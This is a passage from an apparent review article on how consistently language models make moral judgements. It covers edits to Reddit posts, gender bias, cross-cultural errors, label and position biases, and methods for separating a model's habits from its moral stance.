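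The table shows how often each kind of edit changed the verdict. The first column of figures gives a baseline, the share of unedited posts that did not get the same verdict in all three runs.

| Model | No edit | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
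| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits had little effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, which slightly understates the effect. Their 8.3% baseline counts every post on which any of three runs disagreed. When one run out of three disagrees, only a third of the runs depart from the majority verdict, so a single run departed from it on roughly 3% of posts. The models judged each edited post only once, and 7.5% of those verdicts departed from the majority. Surface edits therefore probably did change some verdicts, but about equally in both directions, which makes the changes noise rather than bias.

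Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, and consistently moved verdicts away from blaming one party alone and towards blaming everyone or no one. Third-person versions changed 27.3% of verdicts, and first-person versions changed 21.3%.

The models blamed the other party alone less often when a neutral voice told the story than when it was told in the first person. Allowing for a one-sided account does not explain this, because a judge who had been discounting the narrator's side should become more willing to blame the other party when the narration is neutral. A better defence of the models is that their instructions also changed to suit each format, and changes to the instructions can alter verdicts by themselves.

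Some of the persuasion edits add information that a judge might reasonably consider. For example, one edit added that most people the narrator had talked to thought the narrator had overreacted. It raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, the largest effect of any persuasion edit.

When narrators defended themselves, the models tended to blame them more. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which had often made her anxious. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. After an edit replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic". Across all posts, this kind of remark raised blame of the narrator by 1.9 points. This is the opposite of sycophancy, a model's tendency to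 side with the user regardless of the merits of the case.

Verdicts that blamed the other party were the most stable, while verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed far more often. Verdicts were also more likely to flip after an edit if the model had given varying answers to the unedited post. This suggests that many flips happen in close cases, where a careful person might also hesitate. Still, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. The figure was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen2.5, partly because Qwen2.5 rarely used the verdicts in between.

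### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions while keeping the posts the same, so the model received no new information about the case. In the standard version, the model gave a verdict and then explained it. In another, it explained first. In a third, the same instructions appeared in the system message, a separate block of text developers normally use to set a model's general behaviour.

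Across 1,200 original and edited posts, verdicts under any two of these arrangements agreed only 67.6% of the time on average. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Like GPT-4o-mini on the footbridge case, GPT-4.1 gave steady answers only while the prompt stayed the same. It was then the most consistent of the four models, but moving the instructions to the system message changed 39% of its verdicts, compared with 11% of Claude's. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 unedited posts, but the gap is large.

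The arrangement of the prompt also affected how the model divided blame. When the model gave its verdict first, it put all the blame on one party in 71.0% of cases. That share fell to 67.2% when it explained first, and rose to 78.8% when the instructions were in the system message.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these arrangements affect verdicts more than anything else they tested. The evidence for that ranking is weaker than it looks, because they chose the 1,200 posts so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, so the smaller sample has a higher share of verdicts that flip easily. Even so, changing the order or position of the instructions altered only about 23% of verdicts on the sample's unedited posts, slightly less than changes of point of view did in the full collection.

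Removing the instructions altogether made a bigger difference. When a model received only the post, 55% of verdicts changed. In 21% of cases the model gave no verdict, and the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Part of this is an artefact, because another language model had to infer the verdict from each free-form reply. Two people who tried this on a sample of 100 replies agreed on the exact verdict only 66.1% of the time. But they agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the fall in blame is probably real.

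Most people who ask a chatbot for advice describe their problem without telling it to choose from a list of verdicts. On this evidence, they will usually get sympathy and practical suggestions. The same model can judge harshly in a benchmark and respond leniently in conversation, so benchmark results are a poor guide to the advice people will get.

### Changing who the case is about

When a man and a woman make the same claim for the same reasons, a fair judge should reach the same verdict. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, tested whether nine models do this, using 550 short sentences from an existing collection. For example, "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" counts as fair, and "I deserve a pet from my parents because I am not responsible" counts as unfair. They made 26 variants of each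 sentence by changing the pronoun, replacing it with a name or stating the person's gender. The models had to label each of the 14,850 sentences, including the originals, as fair or unfair.

To compare two groups of sentences, they used the statistical parity difference, which is the share of one group that a model labels fair minus the share of the other:

SPD(A → B) = P(fair | B) − P(fair | A)

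Gemma 2 27B labelled sentences about men fair 14 percentage points less often than sentences about women, even though the claims were the same. This is a difference of −0.140, where 0 means that the model labels both groups fair equally often.

Seven other models showed a bias in the same direction: GPT-4o Mini, three Llama 3 models, two small DeepSeek R1 models and Mistral 7B. The gap was smallest in the smallest DeepSeek model, at 2.4 points. Most of these models labelled sentences about non-binary people fair even more often. GPT-4o Mini labelled them fair 9.8 points more often than sentences about men. The ninth model, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, was the most accurate, but two of the gender gaps the paper gives for it are identical to those for Llama 3.1 8B. One set is probably a copying error, so neither is safe to rely on.

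Every model also labelled sentences that addressed the person as "you" fair less often than third-person ones, and the gap was 36.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that "you" often appears in warnings and reprimands in the training text, and that text about non-binary people is often about fairness. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers did not test either.

Stating someone's gender can change the meaning of a sentence. "I, as a man, deserve a raise" can sound as if being a man were part of the reason, and a fair judge could mark it down for that. This could explain why a sentence gets a lower rating once it mentions gender, but not why one gender gets a higher rating than another, since "I, as a non-binary person, deserve a raise" has the same flaw.

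The models only have to judge whether a reason supports a claim, and a person's gender has no bearing on whether hard work merits a raise. Priority for disadvantaged groups might justify some of the preferences that Xu and colleagues found, but it does not justify favouring a gender here. Each sentence in the collection has an agreed label, so the effect on accuracy can be measured. GPT-4o Mini was 4.6 points more accurate on sentences about women than on those about non-binary people, and the gap for Gemma was 5.8 points. Several models already accepted unfair claims too often, and favouring a group makes that error more common.

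### Whose moral views do models know?

Models also differ in how well they predict the moral views of people in different parts of the world. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared scores from 20 models with the results of two international surveys. The World Values Survey covered 19 moral topics in 55 countries between 2017 and 2020, and a Pew survey from 2013 covered eight topics in 39 countries. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview. For each country and topic, a model had to recall the local norms, reason about whether people there would find the behaviour acceptable, and give a score from −1 to 1.

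The researchers then calculated the correlation between the models' scores and the survey answers. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no such relationship. On the World Values Survey, Claude 3 Opus had the highest correlation, 0.90, and o1-mini had the lowest, 0.67. The average across models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world. Squaring these averages shows that the scores account for about two-thirds of the variation in survey answers in Western regions and just over a third elsewhere.

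The exact size of the gap is uncertain because some of the paper's figures for the Pew survey are inconsistent. For Llama 3.3 70B, the paper gives an improvement of 0.118 between two scoring methods, but the scores it reports, 0.591 and 0.879, differ by 0.288. Correlation is also a limited measure, because a model that overestimated everyone's tolerance by the same amount would still get a perfect score.

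In March 2026, Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They measured the errors language models make when estimating the moral values of people in different countries. The researchers had survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries about six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer the same questions on a five-point scale, and ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

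*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the language models overestimated how much people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia care about moral values overall, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The models tended to overestimate how much people value care and authority in Western countries, and to underestimate how much people value equality and purity in most places.

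The researchers compared the model's estimates of the six values with the survey results and combined the six errors into one figure per country. They squared the errors, added them up and took the square root, so a model that was half a point out on every value would have a total error of about 1.2 points. The total errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

Language does not seem to be the main reason models underestimate the moral values of non-Western populations. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and prompted the models in local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, but the models still underestimated these values. A different questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, produced the same pattern, so the result does not depend on this particular list of values. One weakness is that most of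 the original participants answered online, so they may be better educated and more in touch with other countries than their neighbours.

These are errors of prediction, and a model can be wrong about what Moroccans value even if its own verdicts aren't Western. The errors matter most when models replace survey participants, but they could also affect advice. The researchers give the example of a mental health chatbot that puts personal boundaries ahead of family loyalty, which might suit a user in Boston better than one in Seoul.

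Atari suspects that the errors come partly from the text that models learn from, most of which comes from Western societies, and partly from the fine-tuning that makes chatbots polite, which often relies on Western reviewers. The study did not separate these two influences. It found that the models' estimates may be more accurate for countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. A free press might give models more to learn from, but those countries are also rich and Western, and either fact could explain the result just as well.

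## How can a habit of answering be told apart from a moral view?

A language model that answered "Case 1" to every moral question would have a habit, not a moral view. Someone who looked only at its totals could mistake the habit for a view if Case 1 favoured old people more often than Case 2. Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg argue in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that an earlier study of models' moral preferences made a similar mistake.

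### Labels that looked like values

That study, which Takemoto published in 2024, used the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Takemoto wrote a program to generate such scenarios and asked several models to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". From their choices he estimated how strongly each model favoured the young over the old, people over pets and so on. Most models' choices seemed to match some human preferences, such as saving people rather than pets and more lives rather than fewer.

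Oh and Demberg repeated the study with one of those models, Llama 2 7B, on 50,000 scenarios, and got almost the same results. When they then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed, even though the scenarios were the same. With the new labels, it chose (B) almost every time it gave a usable answer.

Always choosing (B) should have produced no preferences, so Oh and Demberg checked the scenarios and found that Takemoto's program had not balanced the two cases. When a scenario set old people against young ones, choosing Case 1 favoured the old 6,385 times and the young 2,071 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour the old 76% of the time, and one that always answered "Case 2" would seem to favour the young just as often.

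The standard remedy is counterbalancing, in which each kind of option appears equally often under each label and in each position, so a habit of choosing one label cancels out of the totals. Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tested eight models. Two versions of OLMo showed almost no preferences on many of the dimensions, because they chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of scenarios. Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, still had some preferences, but these often differed from the ones Takemoto had reported.

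Counterbalancing corrects the totals but not the individual answers. Oh and Demberg gave four models the same scenarios in 16 forms that differed only in labels, order, punctuation and minor phrasing. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, made the same choice in all 16 forms for only 12.6% of scenarios. The other three did so for at most 1.3%.

Two of the forms help to show whether a model prefers a label or a position. One swapped the labels, so that "Case 2" came first, but left the scenarios where they were. The other swapped the scenarios and left the labels. Mistral 7B changed its choice of scenario 10% of the time in the first form and 78% of the time in the second. A model that always chose "Case 1" would change its choice of scenario in both forms, while one that always chose whatever came first would change only when the scenarios moved. Mistral's results are much closer to the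 second pattern, though Oh and Demberg interpret them as a preference for a label.

They conclude that the models cannot reason morally about such dilemmas. As a check, they asked the models to choose between killing people and sparing them. Llama 3.1 70B got this right 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, so it could follow the format.

Inconsistency in the harder cases can also come from having no moral preference between the options, rather than from a failure of reasoning. Oh and Demberg also picked out scenarios whose two options differed in only one respect. They compared the choice under the original prompt with the choices under two versions of each altered prompt, and counted a flip unless all three matched. A model that guessed would flip 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B flipped 16% of the time when choosing between people and pets, 22% between more and fewer lives,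 and 70% between men and women. It seems to have had a view about people and pets but hardly any about gender. Someone who thinks that men's and women's lives matter equally also has no moral reason to choose either, and might well pick the first option if forced to answer.

The format gives no way to express that view. For most scenarios, the reply from another model, Llama 2 13B, was that it could not choose. Oh and Demberg regard this as a good answer but had to exclude the model because too few of its replies counted as valid.

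### One answer, three possible causes

Yes/no questions create the same difficulty. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked, "Do you approve of breaking the promise? Answer yes or no." It may object to breaking the promise, or it may tend to say "no" or to choose whichever option comes last. Huang points out that a single answer cannot separate these explanations, because the option that expresses disapproval is also the word "no" and comes last. Asking the reverse question, as the researchers who discovered the yes-no bias did, can show that something besides the model's moral verdict affected the answer, but not what it was.

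Huang's method starts with a pair of questions about the same course of action. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, as in "Do you approve?" Let p₋ be the probability that it endorses the action when "no" is the endorsing answer, as in "Do you oppose?" The model's stance z and its bias b are then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time, and no to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. Its stance is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, so it is slightly in favour. Its bias is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, so it leans strongly towards answering "no". The model would look opposed to the action if asked only the first question, and strongly in favour if asked only the second.

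The formulas work because a real preference for the action raises both probabilities, so it cancels out of the difference. A lean towards "no" lowers one and raises the other, so it tends to cancel out of the sum. Both measures run from −1 to 1. A bias of −1 means the model always says no, and a bias of 0 means it says yes exactly half the time across the two questions, as a consistent judge would.

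In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether five models share people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of content. The English part used 3,394 questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence was a definition. Braun concluded that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether that signals agreement or disagreement.

Braun's own counts do not support this conclusion. When a model is asked whether it disagrees that a sentence is a definition, "no" means that the sentence is a definition. A consistent model would therefore answer "no" as often as it gives the equivalent answer to the neutral version. GPT-4o gave the equivalent answer 2,129 times in the neutral version, but answered "no" to the "disagree" version only 1,476 times. Braun instead compared the 1,476 with the 1,265 times that GPT-4o chose the opposite option.

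Applying Huang's formula to Braun's "agree" and "disagree" questions gives a bias of −0.02 for GPT-4o, which is close to none, and between +0.20 and +0.30 for the other four models, a lean towards "yes". Braun always printed "Yes" before "No", so those four models may have been favouring the first option rather than the word "yes".

### Separating the word from its position

To separate these, Huang asked every question in both orders, with "yes" first and with "no" first. This is called crossing, because it combines each version of one feature with each version of the other. If the word attracts the model, the bias stays the same when the order changes. If the position attracts it, the bias changes direction. Half the sum of the two biases therefore gives the effect of the word, and half the difference gives the effect of the position:

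word = ½ (b when "yes" is first + b when "no" is first)

position = ½ (b when "yes" is first − b when "no" is first)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off, for example, had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, meaning it said no about 95% of the time. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word and −0.21 to the position. The model leaned towards "no" and towards the last option, so the two effects added up when "no" came last. When "no" came first, they partly cancelled out, and the formulas imply a bias of about −0.48, which means saying no about 74% of the time.

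A model that favours "yes" might be biased towards the word itself, or it might have a habit of affirming whatever a question proposes. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with letters, as in "Answer ONLY with a single letter: 'A' for yes or 'B' for no." Huang swapped the letters' meanings in half the versions and varied the order and the verb as before, making eight versions of each question. A model biased towards the letter A will choose it whatever it means, while one that tends to affirm will choose whichever letter means yes, both when asked whether it approves and when asked whether it opposes. Huang calls this tendency to affirm "verdict attachment".

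### What the test found

Huang used 20 dilemmas, most of which Cheung and colleagues had also used. They covered killing some people to save others, failing to act, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each, one option broke a moral rule or caused harm for a greater good, while the other kept to the rule. The main analysis used 18 of them because some models refused to answer two about a vet. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning Huang requested. Huang ran 1.35 million trials, each in a fresh session.

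The table gives the results for five configurations. The apparent bias is the bias that would show up if we only reversed the question and kept "yes" as the first option. It equals the sum of the word and position effects, apart from rounding. Positive figures mean a lean towards "yes", towards the first option or towards affirming.

| Configuration | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
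|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias of the 23 configurations, and Luna had one of the smaller ones. But when Luna had to answer with letters, it chose the letter that meant "yes" 71% of the time, while a consistent model would choose it 50% of the time. This was the largest verdict attachment in the study, and a test that only reversed the question would not have detected it.

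The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less certain than they look because only 43% of its complete sets of yes/no answers were usable, and the figure for verdict attachment comes from 11 of the 18 dilemmas. Its lean towards "no" is so strong that missing answers are unlikely to explain it, but the evidence that it had no verdict attachment is weaker.

Letters can also bias answers. Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards B by 0.40, and Llama 2 also leaned towards B in the self-driving car scenarios. Huang tried 13 pairs of labels, including numbers, symbols and words for yes and no in several languages. Labels tended to have a stronger effect the more they resembled a real "yes" or "no". The direction of the position effect also varied with the labels, so a correction for one format could make the bias worse in another.

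Huang found that the form of the question affected every configuration, but with so many effects tested, some would look statistically significant by chance. After a correction for this, and with very small effects left out, 20 of the 23 configurations still showed a bias. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning.

### Is verdict attachment real?

Answering "yes" to an ordinary yes/no question is also affirming, so a strong tendency to affirm should produce too many yeses. Yet Luna answered "yes" only about 46% of the time. Perhaps an about equally strong preference for the word "no" cancelled out the tendency to affirm. Huang's tests with other answer words give little sign of that, because Luna leaned towards "I do" over "I do not" and hardly favoured either of the Chinese words for yes and no. Luna may over-affirm mainly when it has to translate its answer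 into a code.

The effect also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang's main test changed one word, from "approve" to "oppose". A second test, run on three configurations, rewrote the whole question to propose the other course of action, as in the earlier pair about leaving an important call or staying on it. With this change, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero with this many dilemmas, and a lean of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared instead. Huang therefore limits the headline figure to the approve/oppose version.

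Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 leaned even more strongly towards "no" after the rewrite, at −0.96 and −0.94. There is therefore good evidence that some models tend towards a particular word or position, whichever way the question is reversed, but much weaker evidence that others tend to answer in the affirmative whatever the question.

### Measuring the view itself

Identifying a habit does not reveal a model's moral view of the case, so Huang asked the models to rate both courses of action on scales instead of answering yes or no. The 24 versions of the question varied the length of the scale, which end was good, which course was rated, and whether the question asked what was acceptable, what was right or what one should do. The stance, θ (theta), is the average rating of the rule-breaking course minus the average rating of the alternative, after converting both to a scale from 0 to 1. For example,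 average ratings of 0.7 and 0.3 give a stance of +0.4.

Ratings also depend on wording, but much less than yes/no answers do. A model's stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent versions of a question, depending on the configuration, while the biases in yes/no answers reached 0.91. About 90% of the variation came from changing the version and only about 10% from repeating it, so repeating a question is no substitute for rewording it.

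A stance that stays the same through all these changes is a good candidate for a moral view, even if it is unusual. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed sharply with the other models about several dilemmas that involved sacrificing some people for others. On one dilemma, which was set in Rwanda, its stance was +0.99, while the average for the other leading models was −0.67. Huang checked about 20 of its replies to see whether it had misread the scale. It gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, argued for the sacrifice in its explanations, and chose the sacrifice when answering in its own words. A habit of choosing a particular number or word would not produce all three results.

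### Why easy cases hide a bias

With an independent measure of the stance, Huang could ask how it combines with a habit to produce an answer. The proposed model is:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. The susceptibility, m, is how far the form of the question shifts the model's stance, up in one version and down in the other. The other parameter, s, controls how closely the answer follows the stance. If s is small, the model switches abruptly from no to yes as its stance passes zero, but if s is large, it often gives the answer it favours less.

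Suppose a model has m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, and is strongly in favour in one case, with θ = 0.8. The input to the logistic function is (0.8 + 0.3)/0.2 = 5.5 in one version of the question and (0.8 − 0.3)/0.2 = 2.5 in the other. These give probabilities of 99.6% and 92.4%, a difference of only 7 percentage points. In a close case, with θ = 0.1, the inputs are 2 and −1, and the probabilities are 88.1% and 26.9%. The model is just as susceptible to the form of the question as before, but the difference is now 61 points, enough to move it from usually in favour to usually against.

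The table adds a less decisive model with the same susceptibility.

| Stance and decisiveness | p₊ | p₋ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.8, s = 0.2 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 0.07 |
| θ = 0.1, s = 0.2 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 0.61 |
| θ = 0.8, s = 0.9 | 77.2% | 63.5% | 0.14 |
| θ = 0.1, s = 0.9 | 60.9% | 44.5% | 0.16 |

Huang calls the first row's pattern saturation. The model leans so strongly towards one answer that the shift can hardly change it. A test with only easy cases will make any reasonably decisive model look unbiased. Saturation also fits Llama 3.1 70B's results on pets and gender, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that models' verdicts on Reddit posts were least stable in ambiguous cases. People are also most likely to want advice in those cases.

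A small average bias can therefore mean several things. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had almost no word effect, even though it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where a bias would have been easy to see. This is fairly good evidence that the words did not sway it, though it still had a verdict attachment of +0.22. Gemini 3 Flash also looked unbiased, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and it appears from the fitted model to have had two sizeable habits with opposite effects. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that its susceptibility is hard to estimate.

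Being undecided does not by itself create a bias. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was close to undecided on all 18 dilemmas, much like GPT-5.4-mini, but its word effect was −0.70 and GPT-5.4-mini's was about zero.

Huang tested the model by predicting Haiku 4.5's biases on ten new dilemmas, and fixed the predictions before looking at the yes/no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the actual one was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the actual one was −0.32. Both predictions were close, but reusing Haiku's earlier average would have predicted the position effect better. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. Haiku was also close to undecided on all ten dilemmas, so the experiment could not test the model's most useful prediction, that Haiku's bias disappears in easy cases.

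### What reasoning changed

Many recent models can write out reasoning before they answer, and developers let users request more or less of it, but a model may produce none even when asked. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99% of trials and Luna produced none in 60%. When Huang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an allowance of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it typically used seven. A study that compares "low reasoning" with "no reasoning" may therefore be comparing two sets of answers given without reasoning.

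When models did reason at length, the largest biases shrank. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias moved towards zero by 0.70, Haiku 4.5's by 0.31 and Opus 5's by 0.28. Sonnet 4.5's extra pull towards real answer words over arbitrary labels fell from 0.38 to about zero.

Reasoning did not reduce every effect, however. With maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's lean towards the last option shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its lean towards the word "no" did not detectably change. GPT-5.4-mini's apparent bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting, and was still +0.11 at the high setting. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22, but measuring only its apparent bias, which stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 throughout, would have missed this change.

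Some of these comparisons also don't separate the effect of reasoning from changes over time. Huang collected Sonnet 4.6's maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, and the model's behaviour was changing over that summer.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

If answer codes cause much of the trouble, one solution is to avoid them. Huang also asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, and told them not to reply with yes, no or a letter. Huang then used a second language model to record which course of action each reply gave, or that it gave no clear choice, and not to judge the case itself.

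Huang had models from two families transcribe 23,035 replies from 21 of the configurations. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. They never recorded opposite choices in the 22,471 replies where both found a clear choice, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a reply contained a choice. Changing the order or the labels of the transcriber's own options did not reverse any choice in more than 3,000 comparisons.

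Huang also checked 120 of the hardest replies without seeing the transcribers' answers. When Huang and the transcribers both found a choice in a reply, they almost always agreed on what it was. They agreed less often on whether there was a choice, 88% of the time for one family and 78% for the other. This check had only one human reader, who was also the paper's author, but it suggests that the remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether a reply makes a choice, which is plausible.

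Agreement was far higher than for the free-form replies to Reddit posts, where two human readers often disagreed about the exact verdict. This is probably because Huang's prompts required a decision. One began "You must decide" and asked for a single course of action. As expected with such prompts, 97.5% of replies contained a clear choice, but ordinary chatbot advice may not be as easy to classify.

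High agreement between transcribers shows only that the replies were clear. Comparing methods gives better evidence that the replies reflected a stable view. In a typical configuration, the choices in free text correlated at 0.87 with both the ratings and the stance that remained after Huang combined opposite yes/no questions. The three methods have different weaknesses, so a habit of answering is unlikely to explain why they agree. Free text is the simplest of the three ways to learn a model's view of a case. Where software needs a yes or a no, asking both versions of the question in both orders removes much of the distortion, but it doesn't remove verdict attachment.

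### How far the results reach

The 1.35 million trials make each answer rate precise, but the sample size for generalising to other dilemmas is only 18. Huang's simulations suggest that the paper's 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value only about 90% of the time. This hardly matters for an effect of −0.70, but it matters for small effects. The dilemmas are also well known and may have been in the models' training data.

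The method assumes that approving and opposing are opposites. But a person who neither approves nor opposes can answer "no" to both questions without contradiction, and a model might do the same. Huang gives three reasons to doubt that this explains the results. First, the models nearly always committed to a choice when they answered in their own words, although the prompt pushed them to. Second, the pull towards "no" largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", which should not happen if the model were expressing neutrality. Third, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were about equally undecided, but only Sonnet 4.5 showed the pull towards "no".

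The experiment never changed the story, so it did not test how a model would respond to a different narrator or an extra detail. A model could pass every one of Huang's tests and still change whom it blames when someone else tells the story.

The models' behaviour can also change while researchers are studying them. Between June and August 2026, under the same model name and with reasoning off, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's order effect shrank by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091. A measure of its lean towards "no" stayed at −0.273. Anthropic's documentation says that the company does not change a named model's weights but that the software around the model can change. Nobody outside the company can tell what happened, as with GPT-4o's shifting answers to the trolley problem. Huang recommends that anyone combining results from different dates first repeat some of the earlier questions.

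## Do prompts, reasoning or retraining remove a model's bias?

Researchers have tried to reduce bias by rewording prompts, asking models to reason before answering, altering the numbers inside a model while it runs, and retraining models. Most of these remedies reduce some biases in some models. None has removed a model's bias completely, and several have made it worse or replaced it with the opposite bias.

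### How often models choose inaction twice

The most detailed test on moral dilemmas is OMIT, the benchmark (a standard set of test cases) that includes the injured deer. Lee and colleagues give a model two versions of each dilemma, swapping what happens if nobody acts. Answering no to both counts as omission bias, answering yes to both counts as action bias, and giving one of each counts as consistent.

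A model's omission bias rate is the share of pairs where it answers no both times. Its action bias rate is the share where it answers yes both times, and its consistent rate is the remaining share. The three rates add up to 100%, so a remedy that lowers the omission bias rate may raise the action bias rate instead of making the model more consistent.

In this design, "no" always means leaving things alone, so OMIT cannot separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no". In the notation of Huang's yes-no experiments, p₊ is the rate of yeses in the first frame and p₋ is the rate of noes in the second. Pairs with a yes followed by a no count towards both rates and cancel out of p₊ − p₋, so the bias b is the action bias rate minus the omission bias rate.

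Lee and colleagues looked for hard cases by looking for disagreement. They started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, an earlier collection. GPT-5 rewrote them in two frames, which produced 657 usable pairs. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each pair in five roles: a utilitarian, a Kantian deontologist, an Aristotelian virtue ethicist, a care ethicist (who prioritises relationships and people who depend on us) and a contractualist (who looks for the act that nobody affected could reasonably reject).

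The researchers kept a pair only if at least one role favoured one outcome in both frames and at least one other favoured the opposite outcome in both. This left 218 pairs. The deer case would qualify if, for example, the utilitarian wanted the deer killed in both frames and the Kantian wanted it left alive in both.

One small model played all five roles by following different instructions, so disagreement between the roles is weak evidence of what philosophers would think. But the disagreement did pick out dilemmas on which models are inconsistent. Across eight models, the average omission bias rate was about 30% on the chosen pairs, 17% on a random sample of all 657 and 12% on a random sample of the rejected ones. Choosing the longest scenarios would have worked no better than choosing at random. These results fit Huang's finding that easy cases hide a bias, and mean that models would appear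 less biased on a less selective set of dilemmas.

The omission bias rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. In the three model families that Lee and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B and 27B) | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B and 27B) | 27.4% | 16.5% |

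Three comparisons are too few to establish a general rule, and the larger models may also have been trained differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash's low omission bias rate overstates its consistency, because it answered yes twice on another 22.7% of pairs. In total, it was inconsistent on 29% of pairs, compared with 16% for Llama 3.1 70B. Lee and colleagues tested five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, and found omission bias rates from 6.0% to 25.2%.

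### Four prompts

In the baseline condition, models had to answer yes or no at once, without explaining. Lee and colleagues compared this with four other prompts, testing each one separately in the two frames. The table gives averages for the eight models.

| What the model had to do | Two noes | Two yeses | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
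| State a moral principle in one sentence, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, make the best case for the opposite answer, then answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed frame, then answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step lowered the omission bias rate in all eight models and more than halved the average rate. But the average action bias rate more than doubled, so the share of inconsistent pairs fell only from 36% to 28%. On average, the models no longer leaned towards "no", with b moving from −0.24 to about zero. However, GPT-4o-mini still leaned towards "no", and Gemma 3 12B now leaned towards "yes".

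Llama 3.1 70B is the clearest example of one bias replacing another. When it stated a principle first, its omission bias rate fell from 11.0% to 1.4%, but its action bias rate rose from 4.6% to 19.4%, and it became less consistent overall.

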